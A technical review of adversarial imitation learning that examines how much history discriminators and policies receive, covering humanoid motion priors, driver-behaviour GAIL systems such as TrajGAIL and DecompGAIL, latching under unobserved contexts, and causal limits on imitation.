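| $H$ | Time from first to last observation | Share of the stand-up | Share of the backflip |
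|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 s | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.06 s | 4% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.14 s | 8% | 13% |
| 16 | 0.30 s | 16% | 27% |

"History" here therefore means a fraction of one movement. Even the longest of these windows is half the length of the shortest that ASAF used, 32 steps. For the policies that ran on the real robot, Li and colleagues used $H=2$ throughout. The real backflip had a warping distance of 504, close to the 477 of the simulated one with $H=16$, so a discriminator with an input of a fiftieth of a second was enough to teach it. (They also changed the policy's inputs and some of the rewards for the real robot, so this is not a clean comparison of windows.)

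In an extension of the method, Li and colleagues trained the robot to flip once and then stop. To do this, they had to add a variable to the policy's input that records whether the robot has already flipped. They also replaced the discriminator's reward with a constant after the first flip, because otherwise the robot would learn to flip again. In a short window, a second flip looks just like the first, so the discriminator could detect the extra flip only if its input covered both.

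### Windows in motion priors since 2025

Adversarial motion priors have become a common way to make simulated characters and humanoid robots move naturally. The designer supplies a task reward, such as one for walking at a given speed, and the discriminator adds a reward for moving in the style of recorded motion. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, put the discriminator's typical window at two to eight frames.

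Recent humanoid work has mostly stayed near that range. Two consecutive states are still common, as in *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoids to box, and the walking controller *DAMP* (2026). *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a robot to sprint, uses four frames. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses five, and *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), which trains humanoids to move objects, uses ten.

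The Wasserstein loss hasn't replaced least squares either. *Booster Lab* (2026) uses a Wasserstein-style discriminator, but *StyleLoco* (2025) and *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) use least squares instead of the logarithmic loss because it trains more smoothly. Motion priors may need the Wasserstein loss less than WASABI does. Their task reward already gets the robot moving, and many start training episodes from recorded poses, which keeps the imitator close to the demonstrations. WASABI couldn't start episodes this way because its recordings lack joint angles.

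Few studies vary the window. The clearest test comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, who trained a simulated humanoid to recover from pushes. Their demonstrations came from an optimiser that treats the robot as a single rigid body, and their discriminator received momentum, contact forces and foot contacts over $K$ steps. After a push that changed the robot's velocity by 3 m/s, it stayed on its feet in the following share of trials:

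| $K$ | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% |
| 8 | 91.4% |
| 16 | 33.6% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at 16 to the larger input and to differences in timing between the simplified model and the full robot, which a long window overemphasises. This explanation would also fit WASABI's failures with hand-held recordings. The peak at 8 may be less sharp than it looks, because Lee and colleagues report no variation between training runs and kept the other settings fixed, when the other window lengths may have needed different settings.

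*AMOR* (2025) compared windows of 2 frames and 30 frames (about 0.6 seconds) at 50 Hz. Its discriminator trains a policy that continually adjusts the weights of several motion-tracking rewards. This policy put more weight on matching velocities with the 2-frame window, and on the position of the legs and feet with the 30-frame window. The paper states that it is "difficult to draw conclusions" from this, and doesn't report which window produced the better imitation.

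Longer windows and transformer discriminators have therefore not become standard. Transformers in this work tend to be in the policy instead. In *Push the Limit*, the policy uses an attention-based encoder for past sensor readings, while the discriminators take four stacked frames as input. This is reasonable when the discriminator's job is to judge style, since a few frames are enough to show a limp or a jerky step.

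Short windows work less well when the recordings contain several behaviours. An imitator that has mastered only one behaviour still produces only windows that match the demonstrations, however long the windows are. Most of the remedies that Li, Hutter and Krause describe give the policy, and often the discriminator too, a label or learned code for the intended behaviour. *T-GMP* (2026) instead gives its discriminator a map of the terrain, so that each style stays matched to the terrain where it belongs.

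Extra inputs can also substitute for memory of an earlier stage of a task. In *PhysHSI* (2025), a humanoid walks up to an object, lifts it, carries it and puts it down. The discriminator receives the object's position, which can indicate the stage the robot has reached because the scene reflects what has happened so far. In the delayed-cue example, the scene contains no trace of the cue, so no additional measurement of the present could replace a longer input.

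## Imitating human drivers: recurrent policies and the two TrajGAIL systems

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain far more human behaviour than a person can demonstrate by carrying a robot. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) used such recordings to extend GAIL to policies with memory. But their discriminator has no memory and scores one state-action pair at a time, as in the GAIL-RF design for simulated robots.

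### Highway driving with memory only in the policy

The recordings come from NGSIM, a public dataset with 45 minutes of traffic on each of two Californian highways, captured at ten frames per second. The imitator controls one car in a simulator that replays the other cars from the recordings. At each step it receives 51 numbers, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distances to nearby cars, and chooses an acceleration and a turn rate. An episode lasts ten seconds, or 100 steps, unless the car crashes, leaves the road or reverses.

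Kuefler and colleagues trained one recurrent and one feed-forward policy with GAIL, and one of each with behavioural cloning. Their other baselines were a fixed Gaussian unaffected by the road, a regression model and a hand-written controller. They ran each model 20 times on each of 1,000 recorded scenes.

One measure compared each simulated car with the real driver it replaced for up to five seconds. Feed-forward behavioural cloning stayed closest for about two seconds and then drifted away, while GAIL's errors grew more slowly. The hand-written controller stayed close to the centre of the lane, which real drivers don't always do.

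The remaining measures compared whole sets of trajectories. Recurrent GAIL came closest to the human data on lane changes, collisions and time spent off the road, but it rarely braked hard. Its distributions of speed and acceleration were also close to the human ones, but those of turn rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) were not. Kuefler and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the policy alternating between small left and right turns on straight roads.

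A per-step discriminator can't detect excessive jerk, because jerk depends on two successive accelerations and the 51 numbers don't include the previous action. Excessive jerk is likely because the policy draws each action from a Gaussian with independent noise. If a person's accelerations at successive steps have a correlation of 0.98, an imitator with the same spread of accelerations but no correlation between them produces about seven times as much jerk, even though each step looks human on its own. A two-step window would be enough to detect the difference. The turn-rate error needs another explanation, since a per-step discriminator could in principle detect a wrong distribution of turn rates.

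Memory in the policy improved results under GAIL but mostly not under behavioural cloning. The discriminator had no memory in any run, so the study provides no evidence about whether a discriminator benefits from it.

The measures also cover too short a time to reveal a driver's habits. The average number of lane changes in ten seconds doesn't distinguish one driver who weaves from several who each change lanes once. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) extended the simulation to 20 seconds and let the learned policy drive 100 cars at once. The recordings limit how long each car can be followed, because a car at 100 km/h crosses the 640-metre Los Angeles section in 23 seconds.

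### Two systems for choosing a route

Decisions far apart on a city route are more tightly linked, because a driver usually has a destination in mind before the first turn. Two groups independently built systems called *TrajGAIL* to imitate such decisions. Choi, Kim and Yeo (2020) generate vehicle routes as sequences of road links, the stretches of road between junctions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) model how taxi drivers search for their next passenger.

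Choi and colleagues treat the problem as partially observable. The current link doesn't reveal the driver's destination or trip purpose, but the links already visited provide clues. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the drivers are non-Markovian. They show that one driver, passing through the same map cell at 10 a.m., chose different directions depending on where she had come from. This is weak evidence for long memory, since a driver who enters a cell from the west is probably heading east, and the previous step alone shows which side she entered from.

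The two explanations lead to similar designs:

| | Choi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Straight on, left, right, end the trip | Move to one of eight neighbouring cells, stay, end the search |
| Policy's input | All links visited so far | Current place, time and traffic, with all earlier states and actions |
| Discriminator's input | The same links and the action just taken | The same history and the action just taken |
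| Encoding of history | A separate recurrent network for each | A separate transformer for each |
| Reward | At every step | At every step |

In each training round, the policy encodes the history, draws an action, adds the new location to the history and repeats until it chooses to stop. The discriminator then scores each action together with the history before it, and that score becomes the action's reward. An ideal discriminator of this kind can detect any difference between complete trajectories, even though it scores one action at a time.

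Choi and colleagues adopted this design after standard GAIL produced very long routes with many loops. Each turn in a loop can be one that real drivers make, so a per-step discriminator may not give it a low score. The reward is also never negative, which favors longer routes, an effect called survival bias. With their discount factor of 0.95 and a discriminator that always outputs 0.5, a route of 10 links receives a total reward of 5.6 and a route of 20 links receives 8.9. A discriminator with memory doesn't remove this incentive, but it can withhold the reward when a car passes the same junction again. Choi and colleagues give no figures for the loops, and they gave memory to both the policy and the discriminator.

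To keep the discriminator from improving much faster than the policy, they updated the policy six times and the discriminator twice in each round. They also generated up to 20,000 routes per round, because with too few the policy ended up producing only a handful of different routes. An entropy bonus encouraged further variety. Zhang and colleagues used no entropy bonus and relied on trust-region policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

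Both systems give each network its own memory. GAIL-RR did the same but failed on four of six robots. The amount of data may be one reason for the better outcome here, since Choi and colleagues trained on at least 14,000 routes per dataset, whereas GAIL-RR had only 50 demonstrations.

### Individual routes and the distribution of routes

Most of Choi and colleagues' demonstrators were not human. They used the traffic simulator AIMSUN to produce 15 datasets of 20,000 routes each, combining three patterns of travel with five rules for choosing a route. The human data are 59,553 taxi trips through the Gangnam district of Seoul on a single day. (They trained on 41,687 of these and report a test set of 9,866, which leaves 8,000 trips unaccounted for.)

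The baselines were a Markov chain, which predicts the next link from the current one; an LSTM trained to predict the next link, which amounts to behavioural cloning with memory; and two versions of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. One matches how often drivers visit each link, and the other matches how often they take each action there.

Choi and colleagues evaluated individual routes with two scores from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a generated route's sequences of up to four links also occur in real routes. METEOR aligns the generated route with a real one. On the Gangnam data, TrajGAIL scored 0.997 on both, while the LSTM scored 0.973 on BLEU and 0.990 on METEOR.

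BLEU can be high for a route whose turns are all plausible but which makes no sense as a whole. Suppose two real trips share three consecutive links. A route that follows the first trip to the end of the shared stretch and then follows the second contains only four-link sequences that occur in real trips, so it can get a perfect score even if it leads back towards its start. METEOR is more likely to give such a route a lower score, because no single real trip matches all of it. Neither score measures variety, so an imitator that always produces the same real route scores perfectly on both.

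To compare whole datasets, Choi and colleagues measured how often each complete route occurs. They report the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. This compares trajectory distributions directly, except that it ignores timing. The simulated results below are averages over the five route-choice rules (lower is better).

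| Data | Markov chain | LSTM | Inverse RL, link visits | Inverse RL, link-action pairs | TrajGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one origin and destination | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Simulated, many origins, main flow one way | 0.320 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.202 |
| Simulated, many origins, main flow both ways | 0.338 | 0.259 | 0.526 | 0.443 | 0.199 |
| Gangnam taxis | 0.470 | 0.482 | 0.710 | 0.556 | 0.423 |

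The Markov chain does as well as TrajGAIL when there is one origin and one destination, because a car's past route gives little information about where it is going. Both recurrent models do better than the Markov chain when there are many origins, because a memoryless model mixes up trips that cross, sending cars from one origin to the destination of cars from another.

On the human data, the LSTM did slightly worse than the Markov chain, so memory in the policy did not improve results by itself. TrajGAIL did best. Its policy is similar to the LSTM but learns through reinforcement learning, from a discriminator that also has memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Choi and colleagues credit the improvement to rewards that account for the rest of the trip, but a per-step discriminator could provide such rewards too. They did not test a recurrent policy trained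 with a per-step discriminator on the same routes.

A distance of 0.423 is also hard to judge, because two samples of real trips would differ too, especially since many Gangnam routes are rare. Choi and colleagues don't report the distance between two such samples. They also give no real-data comparison for their count of unknown routes, meaning generated routes that don't occur in the real data. TrajGAIL produced 181 among 20,000, while each of the other models produced more than 2,000. The low count rules out frequent nonsense routes, but real drivers also take routes that an earlier sample doesn't contain. If a fresh set of 20,000 taxi trips contained 1,000 unknown routes, 181 would be too few. Unknown routes account for little of the 0.423, so most of the difference must come from how often TrajGAIL takes the known routes.

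### How far back taxi drivers' decisions reach

Zhang and colleagues used only human data. Their main dataset contains GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen over three months, and they report results for 50 randomly chosen drivers. Each step covers five minutes. Searches for a passenger last 11 steps on average, and over 90% last fewer than 23. The second dataset contains public transport trips, which average only 1.1 transfers.

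They compared TrajGAIL with standard GAIL, with GAIL given a fixed number of past steps, and with a version that uses LSTMs. They left out inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards because they considered it too simple for human decisions, and they didn't include behavioural cloning. The policy and the discriminator change together in every comparison, so these results don't isolate the effect of the discriminator's memory either.

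Two of their measures concern individual trajectories. Route overlap is the share of travelled distance that generated and real trajectories have in common, and log likelihood is the average log probability that the policy gives to held-out human trajectories. The third measure, length divergence, compares the distributions of trajectory lengths across a whole dataset. For the taxi searches, TrajGAIL's average overlap was 76.7%, between 8.7 and 46.6 percentage points above the baselines, and it had the best average on the other two measures as well. The results on public transport were closer:

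| Measure | GAIL | GAIL with nine past steps | GAIL with LSTMs | TrajGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route overlap (higher is better) | 64.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 76.3% |
| Log likelihood (higher is better) | −1.05 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Length divergence (lower is better) | 6.16 | 3.42 | 3.62 | 2.55 |

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the fixed history from 1 to 45 steps on the taxi data and found that all three measures improved as it grew. They conclude that drivers' decisions depend heavily on all the previous steps. But part of the improvement may arise simply because a long enough history shows how long the search has lasted. A policy with this information can stop at more realistic times, even if the driver's earlier locations are irrelevant. Fewer than 10% of searches are long enough for a history of more than 23 steps to matter.

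They attribute the LSTM version's weaker results to memory decay but don't test this. Such decay would be surprising in searches that average 11 steps, since the LSTM discriminator in BabyAI worked on episodes of about that length.

None of the three measures is a reliable test for senseless routes. Route overlap, as Zhang and colleagues define it, ignores order, so a taxi that wanders aimlessly along familiar streets could score well. Length divergence ignores the route altogether. Log likelihood depends on the whole history, but it mainly penalises an imitator for leaving out human behaviour. If an imitator produced absurd routes 10% of the time and matched the driver otherwise, the log likelihood of a complete human route would fall by only 0.11.

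Even a measure that summarises a complete trajectory can discard the order of events. *PateGail* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trained a generator of people's daily movements with discriminators that receive all the places visited so far. Two of its measures are the number of distinct places a person visits in a day and the radius of gyration, which describes how widely those places spread around their centre. On data from a mobile network, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from real users was 0.038 for distinct places and 0.056 for the radius, compared with 0.113 and 0.144 for the best baselines. Visiting the same places in a random order would change neither measure, so although the generator reproduced how far people range, it may not have reproduced how they organise a day.

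### Giving the discriminator less of the scene

A history-conditioned discriminator in traffic can also receive the histories of other road users. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can make training unstable. It simulates traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with up to 128 road users sharing one learned policy. A standard discriminator scores each driver from the driver's own movements, the map and the movements of nearby road users. If two neighbours collide, it can give a low score to a driver who did nothing wrong, because the human data contain few such collisions.

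Guo and colleagues trained this discriminator with 5 neighbours, with 10, and with all neighbours within 60 metres. As the number grew, its scores became lower and more variable, and the simulated traffic became less realistic. Their alternative, DecompGAIL, scores the driver's history with the map, and separately with each neighbour's history. It never receives two neighbours together or a neighbour with the map, so it can't penalise the driver for how neighbours interact with each other or with the map. The driver's reward is the sum of these scores, with more weight on closer neighbours.

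A policy pretrained by behavioural cloning scored 0.7836 on Waymo's overall measure of realism, which combines speeds, distances, collisions and departures from the road. Adversarial training with DecompGAIL raised the score to 0.7889. When the discriminator left out the comparison with the map, the policy scored 0.7801, and when it left out the comparisons with neighbours, the policy scored 0.7772. Both scores are lower than the policy's score before adversarial training. The differences are small and come from eight-second simulations.

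The experiment changes which road users the discriminator can compare but does not vary how much of the past it receives. Long histories could still cause a similar problem, because a driver's past mistakes can lower later scores, as a neighbour's collision can.

Other recent discriminators differ widely in their inputs. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) still gives the discriminator a single observation and action, and adds an adjustable offset to the reward to counter survival bias. *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) uses a recurrent discriminator that compares sequences of pedestrians' velocities. It can relate distant moments of a walk, but it can't determine whether the pedestrian is heading somewhere sensible because its input doesn't include the surroundings.

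## When the demonstrator knows something the imitator must infer

A demonstrator may know something the imitator has to infer, such as a city driver's destination. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study the general problem in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Each episode has a context $c$, such as a destination or a target speed, which is drawn at random at the start and stays fixed until the end. The demonstrator's policy $\pi_E(a\mid s,c)$ depends on the current state and the context, while the imitator's policy $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ can depend only on the history.

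An imitator that doesn't know the context will make some early mistakes. Whether it recovers depends largely on whether training evaluates it on its own histories or only on the demonstrator's.

### How an early mistake confirms itself

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a model trained on the recordings learns that the opened box always holds the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks at random but still predicts the prize with certainty, because it treats its own guess as if an informed demonstrator had made it.

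If the choice repeats, the false belief also affects what the imitator does next. Swamy and colleagues use a problem with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. After every pull, a signal indicates with 80% accuracy whether the lever was correct. The imitator picks a lever at random, lever 1, and gets a negative signal. This signal is four times as likely if lever 1 is wrong, so the probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 20% to 6%.

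An imitator trained by behavioural cloning on full histories reaches the opposite conclusion. In the recordings, the demonstrator is 36 times as likely to pull lever 1 when it is correct as when some other lever is. This ratio outweighs the negative signal, so the imitator treats lever 1 as nine times as likely to be correct as each alternative, a probability of 69%. It will therefore probably pull lever 1 again, and if it then receives a second negative signal, the probability rises to 95%.

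The two inferences differ by one factor:

$$\begin{aligned}
p_{\text{off}}(c\mid h_t)&\propto p(c)\prod_{i<t}\pi_E(a_i\mid s_i,c)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c),\\
p_{\text{on}}(c\mid h_t)&\propto p(c)\prod_{i<t}P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c).
\end{aligned}$$

The first is correct for histories the demonstrator produced, and behavioural cloning uses it implicitly. The second is correct for the imitator's own histories, because the imitator's actions provide information about the context only through their effects. Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition "latching".

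They simulated both kinds of inference for many combinations of demonstrator error and signal error, running 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each. The correct inference matched the demonstrator wherever the signal carried any information. The other kind switched abruptly between success and failure after small changes in either error rate. Where it failed, it kept pulling its first lever and was right in only a fifth of episodes. The abruptness makes sense because, in the example above, a single negative signal outweighs the pull only if the signal is right more than 36 times in 37. The imitators calculated their beliefs from known probabilities, so the simulation involved no trained networks.

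Latching also occurs in trained systems. Swamy and colleagues cite reports of it in steering, acceleration and braking. One of these is the highway study by Kuefler and colleagues, where memory mostly didn't help behavioural cloning.

In the left-or-right example, an imitator that repeats its own first action copies the demonstrator faithfully, because the demonstrator's side is arbitrary. But with the levers, the demonstrator's choice depends on a fact about the environment, and the imitator can tell from the signals whether it has that fact right. An imitator that always repeats its first lever gets a positive signal 32% of the time, compared with 74% for the demonstrator.

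Behavioural cloning doesn't detect this gap because it evaluates the imitator only on the demonstrator's histories, where repeating the last action is usually right. A discriminator receives the imitator's own episodes, so it can penalise the excess of negative signals. It doesn't need memory here, provided that its input includes the signal, because the failure is visible in single steps, as with the door that stays shut too often.

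### Test functions on histories

Swamy and colleagues describe the discriminator as searching for the test function whose average differs most between the demonstrator and the imitator. A test function $f(s,a,c)$ assigns a number to an action in a given state and context, and the true reward is one example. Because the discriminator can't observe the context, it must use a stand-in $\tilde f(h,a)$ that depends on the history instead.

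They then define three errors at step $t$, each for a suitable class of stand-ins. Write $\tilde f(h_t,\pi)$ for the average of $\tilde f$ over the actions that the imitator may choose after history $h_t$, and $\tilde f(h_t,\pi_E)$ for the same average over the demonstrator's actions in the current context. The errors are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_{\text{rew}}(t)&=\sup_{\tilde f}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\tilde f(h_t,\pi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\tilde f(h_t,\pi_E)\big]\\
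\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)&=\sup_{\tilde f}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\tilde f(h_t,\pi)-\tilde f(h_t,\pi_E)\big]\\
\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)&=\sup_{\tilde f}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\tilde f(h_t,\pi_E)-\tilde f(h_t,\pi)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages over the imitator's histories and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}$ over the demonstrator's.

The first compares the imitator's episodes with the demonstrator's, as GAIL does. The second compares their actions after the same imitator history. The third compares their actions after the demonstrator's histories, as behavioural cloning does. DAgger reduces the second error by repeatedly asking the demonstrator what it would do in situations the imitator has reached, but recordings alone can't provide those answers.

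The identifiability assumption requires the stand-in to become accurate as the history grows:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\sup_{\pi,\,a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\,c}\big[f(s_T,a,c)-\tilde f(h_T,a)\big]=0.$$

In the lever problem, a suitable stand-in for the reward equals 1 for the lever with the highest share of positive signals so far and 0 for the others. It becomes accurate only if the imitator keeps trying every lever, so Swamy and colleagues add random pulls. (As printed, their assumption allows a different stand-in for each context, which would make it trivially true. The argument needs one stand-in that works for all contexts.)

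### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the average imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's average reward per step minus the imitator's. As episodes become infinitely long, the gap is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{rew}}(\infty),\qquad H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)+\delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big),$$

depending on which error training controls. Here $\epsilon(\infty)$ is the long-run error, $H$ bounds what it costs the demonstrator to recover from one mistake, and $\delta_{\text{off}}$ is the error of the stand-in.

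The proof for GAIL-like methods uses the fact that the true reward is one of the test functions, so the expected rewards at step $t$ differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}(t)$ plus the stand-in's error. The gap is the average of these differences over $T$ steps. As $T$ grows, any fixed number of early mistakes contributes less to the average and the stand-in's error shrinks toward zero, leaving only the long-run error.

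The argument for behavioural cloning has to allow for a wrong action that changes every later reward. Each error can then count up to $T$ times, which cancels the division by $T$, so the errors add up instead of averaging out. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with an imitator that walks along a cliff and falls at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. Its error on the demonstrator's histories tends to zero, yet its chance of still being on the path after 99 steps is 1 in 100. A discriminator that receives the imitator's own states would detect that it is at the bottom. (Their calculation adds up the probabilities of falling as if the imitator could fall more than once, so the gap it gives grows without limit, which bounded rewards rule out. The imitator still fails.)

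The guarantee is of little use for short episodes. If an imitator needs 20 steps to identify the context and earns nothing until then, it loses 2% of the reward in a 1,000-step episode and all of it in a 20-step one. The taxi drivers' searches for passengers averaged 11 steps. The theorem also assumes a fixed context, so it doesn't cover a driver who changes destination halfway.

A further result is that, for GAIL-like methods, the gap is at most $\epsilon$ when the policy and test function are within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, provided some history-based policy can drive the errors to zero. But gradient training of two neural networks isn't guaranteed to get that close. The gap also measures only reward, so even a gap of zero doesn't imply that the imitator and demonstrator have the same trajectory distribution.

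### Two robots with a hidden target speed

Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to make simulated robots run at a target speed known to the demonstrator. On HalfCheetah, the imitator is told only whether it is above or below the target. On Ant, it is told nothing about the target until step 200, when it is given the target itself. The researchers compared behavioural cloning with DAgger, testing each with a network that received only the current state and with a recurrent network that received the last five states and four actions. All methods started from 25 demonstrations, and the results are averages over four runs.

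The demonstrators' returns were 560 on HalfCheetah and 300 on Ant. Swamy and colleagues plot the imitators' returns but do not tabulate them. Adding history lowered the return of behavioural cloning on both robots but did not sharply lower DAgger's. In its own episodes, DAgger matched the demonstrator's actions much more closely than behavioural cloning did, and by the end of an episode the match was closest when DAgger had history.

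This supports the account of latching, but it isn't a strong test of inference from history. A five-step history is short, and on Ant no amount of history reveals the target before step 200. The experiments also include no adversarial method, so the argument about discriminators rests on the theorem.

### The case against raw history

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) objects that a sequence model over the raw history also receives variables it should ignore. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated ant walks through a maze in a wind that pushes it and deflects its compass. The demonstrator knows the ant's true heading, but the imitator has only the compass. The compass helps predict the demonstrator's turns during training, but when the wind changes, the same readings lead the imitator into walls. A longer history doesn't solve this, because using the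 compass still lowers the training loss.

Their remedy requires knowing the task's causal diagram in advance. An algorithm uses the diagram to select inputs that don't create such spurious associations, and keeps only those from the last $k$ steps. For the ant, it keeps positions, joint angles and velocities but drops the compass. A second task puts a humanoid in a maze where earth tremors distort a vibration sensor.

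The table gives success rates after the wind or tremors changed, first with the selected inputs and then with all inputs. SQIL, one of ASAF's baselines, uses fixed rewards, while IQ-Learn infers rewards from a learned value function.

| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 77.9% / 0% | 39.8% / 0% | 10.4% / 5.4% | 8.0% / 5.0% |
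| GAIL | 74.1% / 0% | 7.3% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SQIL | 90.7% / 0% | 45.0% / 0% | 24.7% / 0.1% | 8.0% / 0% |
| IQ-Learn | 84.3% / 0% | 58.9% / 0% | 19.1% / 2.4% | 3.0% / 0% |
| Demonstrator | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |

Selecting inputs made a large difference for the ant, but only once the wind and tremors changed. During training they hadn't changed yet, so both versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned similar returns.

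Tagor and colleagues also varied the window length in the large ant maze. Windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best. Most methods did much worse with no past steps or with 100, although behavioural cloning still did well at 100. Tagor and colleagues attribute the failures of SQIL and IQ-Learn at 100 steps to unstable value learning on large inputs. They didn't test a recurrent summary, which wouldn't grow with the window length, so they haven't tested their argument against sequence models experimentally.

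The case for short windows also depends on the task, because it relies on the assumption that hidden influences fade within $k$ steps. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that persistent hidden goals break this assumption. Swamy and colleagues' contexts break it too. In the lever problem, a ten-step window would discard all but the latest ten signals the imitator had collected.

When Tagor and colleagues reduced the compass distortion to 85% of its usual strength, GAIL with all inputs still succeeded in 38.4% of attempts at the medium maze, while the other three methods with all inputs never did. They suggest that training on the imitator's own episodes helps, as Swamy and colleagues' theory predicts. However, GAIL also had up to 10 million steps of experience, compared with 2 million for SQIL and IQ-Learn.

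### From policies to discriminators

Latching is a problem for policies because a policy's mistakes become part of its later input. A discriminator doesn't act, so its mistakes don't feed back into its input. It can also legitimately use past actions as evidence, since a poor match between early actions and the context is a real difference between the imitator and the demonstrator.

The objection about the compass applies here too. If both networks receive the compass, the discriminator rewards the policy for reproducing the association between compass readings and turns. If only the discriminator receives it, the policy can't reproduce the association and gets a penalty it can't avoid. Tagor and colleagues gave both networks the same selected inputs and didn't test them separately.

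Private information also invalidates ASAF's formula, because the environment's terms no longer cancel. In the lever problem, after a first pull of lever 1, the signal is positive 74% of the time for the demonstrator and 32% for an imitator that chose at random. An ordinary recurrent discriminator can learn this difference, but a recurrent version of ASAF compares only action probabilities. Just after each copy, its gradient is half the behavioural cloning gradient, which is zero at the cloned policy. Training can therefore settle on an imitator that latches.

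An ordinary recurrent discriminator can detect differences that the imitator cannot remove. In the lever problem, the first signal is negative in 26% of the demonstrator's episodes and 68% of the imitator's, and it stays in the history however well the imitator plays afterwards. If the discriminator may use any function of the history, $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}$ therefore never falls below 0.42, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the imitator catches up. Swamy and colleagues avoid this by allowing only one test function, the stand-in for the true reward, but someone who trains a discriminator because the reward is unknown can't do the same.

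The same problem affects exploration. *A Bayesian Solution to the Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that a fully informed demonstrator never shows the exploration that the imitator needs. Useful exploration therefore gives a discriminator with a long memory evidence that the episode came from the imitator. The paper's method combines the demonstrations with prior assumptions about the reward, which can encourage exploration.

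### Information that never reaches the history

Sometimes an imitator cannot match the demonstrator however much it explores. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drone recordings of highway traffic, which capture positions and speeds but not tail lights. The human driver responds to the tail light of the car in front. In the paper's simplified model, the light is on half the time, independently of everything recorded, and the driver earns a reward of 1 by always responding correctly. An imitator that reproduces the recorded action frequencies exactly earns 0.5 on average. No other policy based on the recorded variables can do better, because they carry no information about the light.

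Zhang and colleagues prove when imitation remains possible given only the causal diagram and the recordings. Some set of the imitator's inputs must account for every influence shared by the demonstrator's action and the reward. If the tail light affected the driver's action but not the reward, the imitator could match the driver's reward by taking each action as often as the driver does given the recorded variables. It still wouldn't reproduce the driver's response to the light.

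*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes how an imitator without the demonstrator's private information learns the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over that information. In its example, a demonstrator that knows which door has the highest reward always opens it immediately. An imitator without that knowledge also learns to open a door immediately, but has to guess which one.

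A discriminator limited to the same recordings can make a flawed imitator look successful. In the tail-light model, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input when the imitator reproduces the recorded frequencies, even though the imitator responds to the light incorrectly half the time. On a real road, the mistakes would probably show up later, as a gap that closes too fast or a sudden stop, and a discriminator that received those later steps could detect them. The imitator still couldn't learn from the light when to brake, although it might learn to keep a longer distance than the human driver.

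## How many demonstrations trajectory matching needs

Even if the history contains everything the demonstrator knows, there may be too few demonstrations to learn how the demonstrator uses that information. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that for some non-Markovian demonstrators, the number of demonstrations needed to match the trajectory distribution grows exponentially with episode length.

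### A demonstrator without a pattern

Their proof uses an environment with $S$ states and episodes of $H$ steps, in which every step is a cue. The first state is always the same. At each of the other $H-1$ steps, the environment moves to one of $S-1$ states with equal probability, whatever the demonstrator does. The demonstrator takes one fixed action until the last step, where it chooses between two actions. That choice can be any function of the whole path of states.

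With $S=11$ and $H=7$, the demonstrator is like a person who reads a six-digit number one digit at a time and then presses a left or right button, with an arbitrary answer for each of the million possible numbers. With $S=3$ and $H=11$, the person instead reads a sequence of ten coin flips, of which there are 1,024.

In the theorem, the learner has $N=(S-1)^{H-1}-1$ recordings, one fewer than the number of paths. The error is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all trajectories and equals twice the total variation distance.

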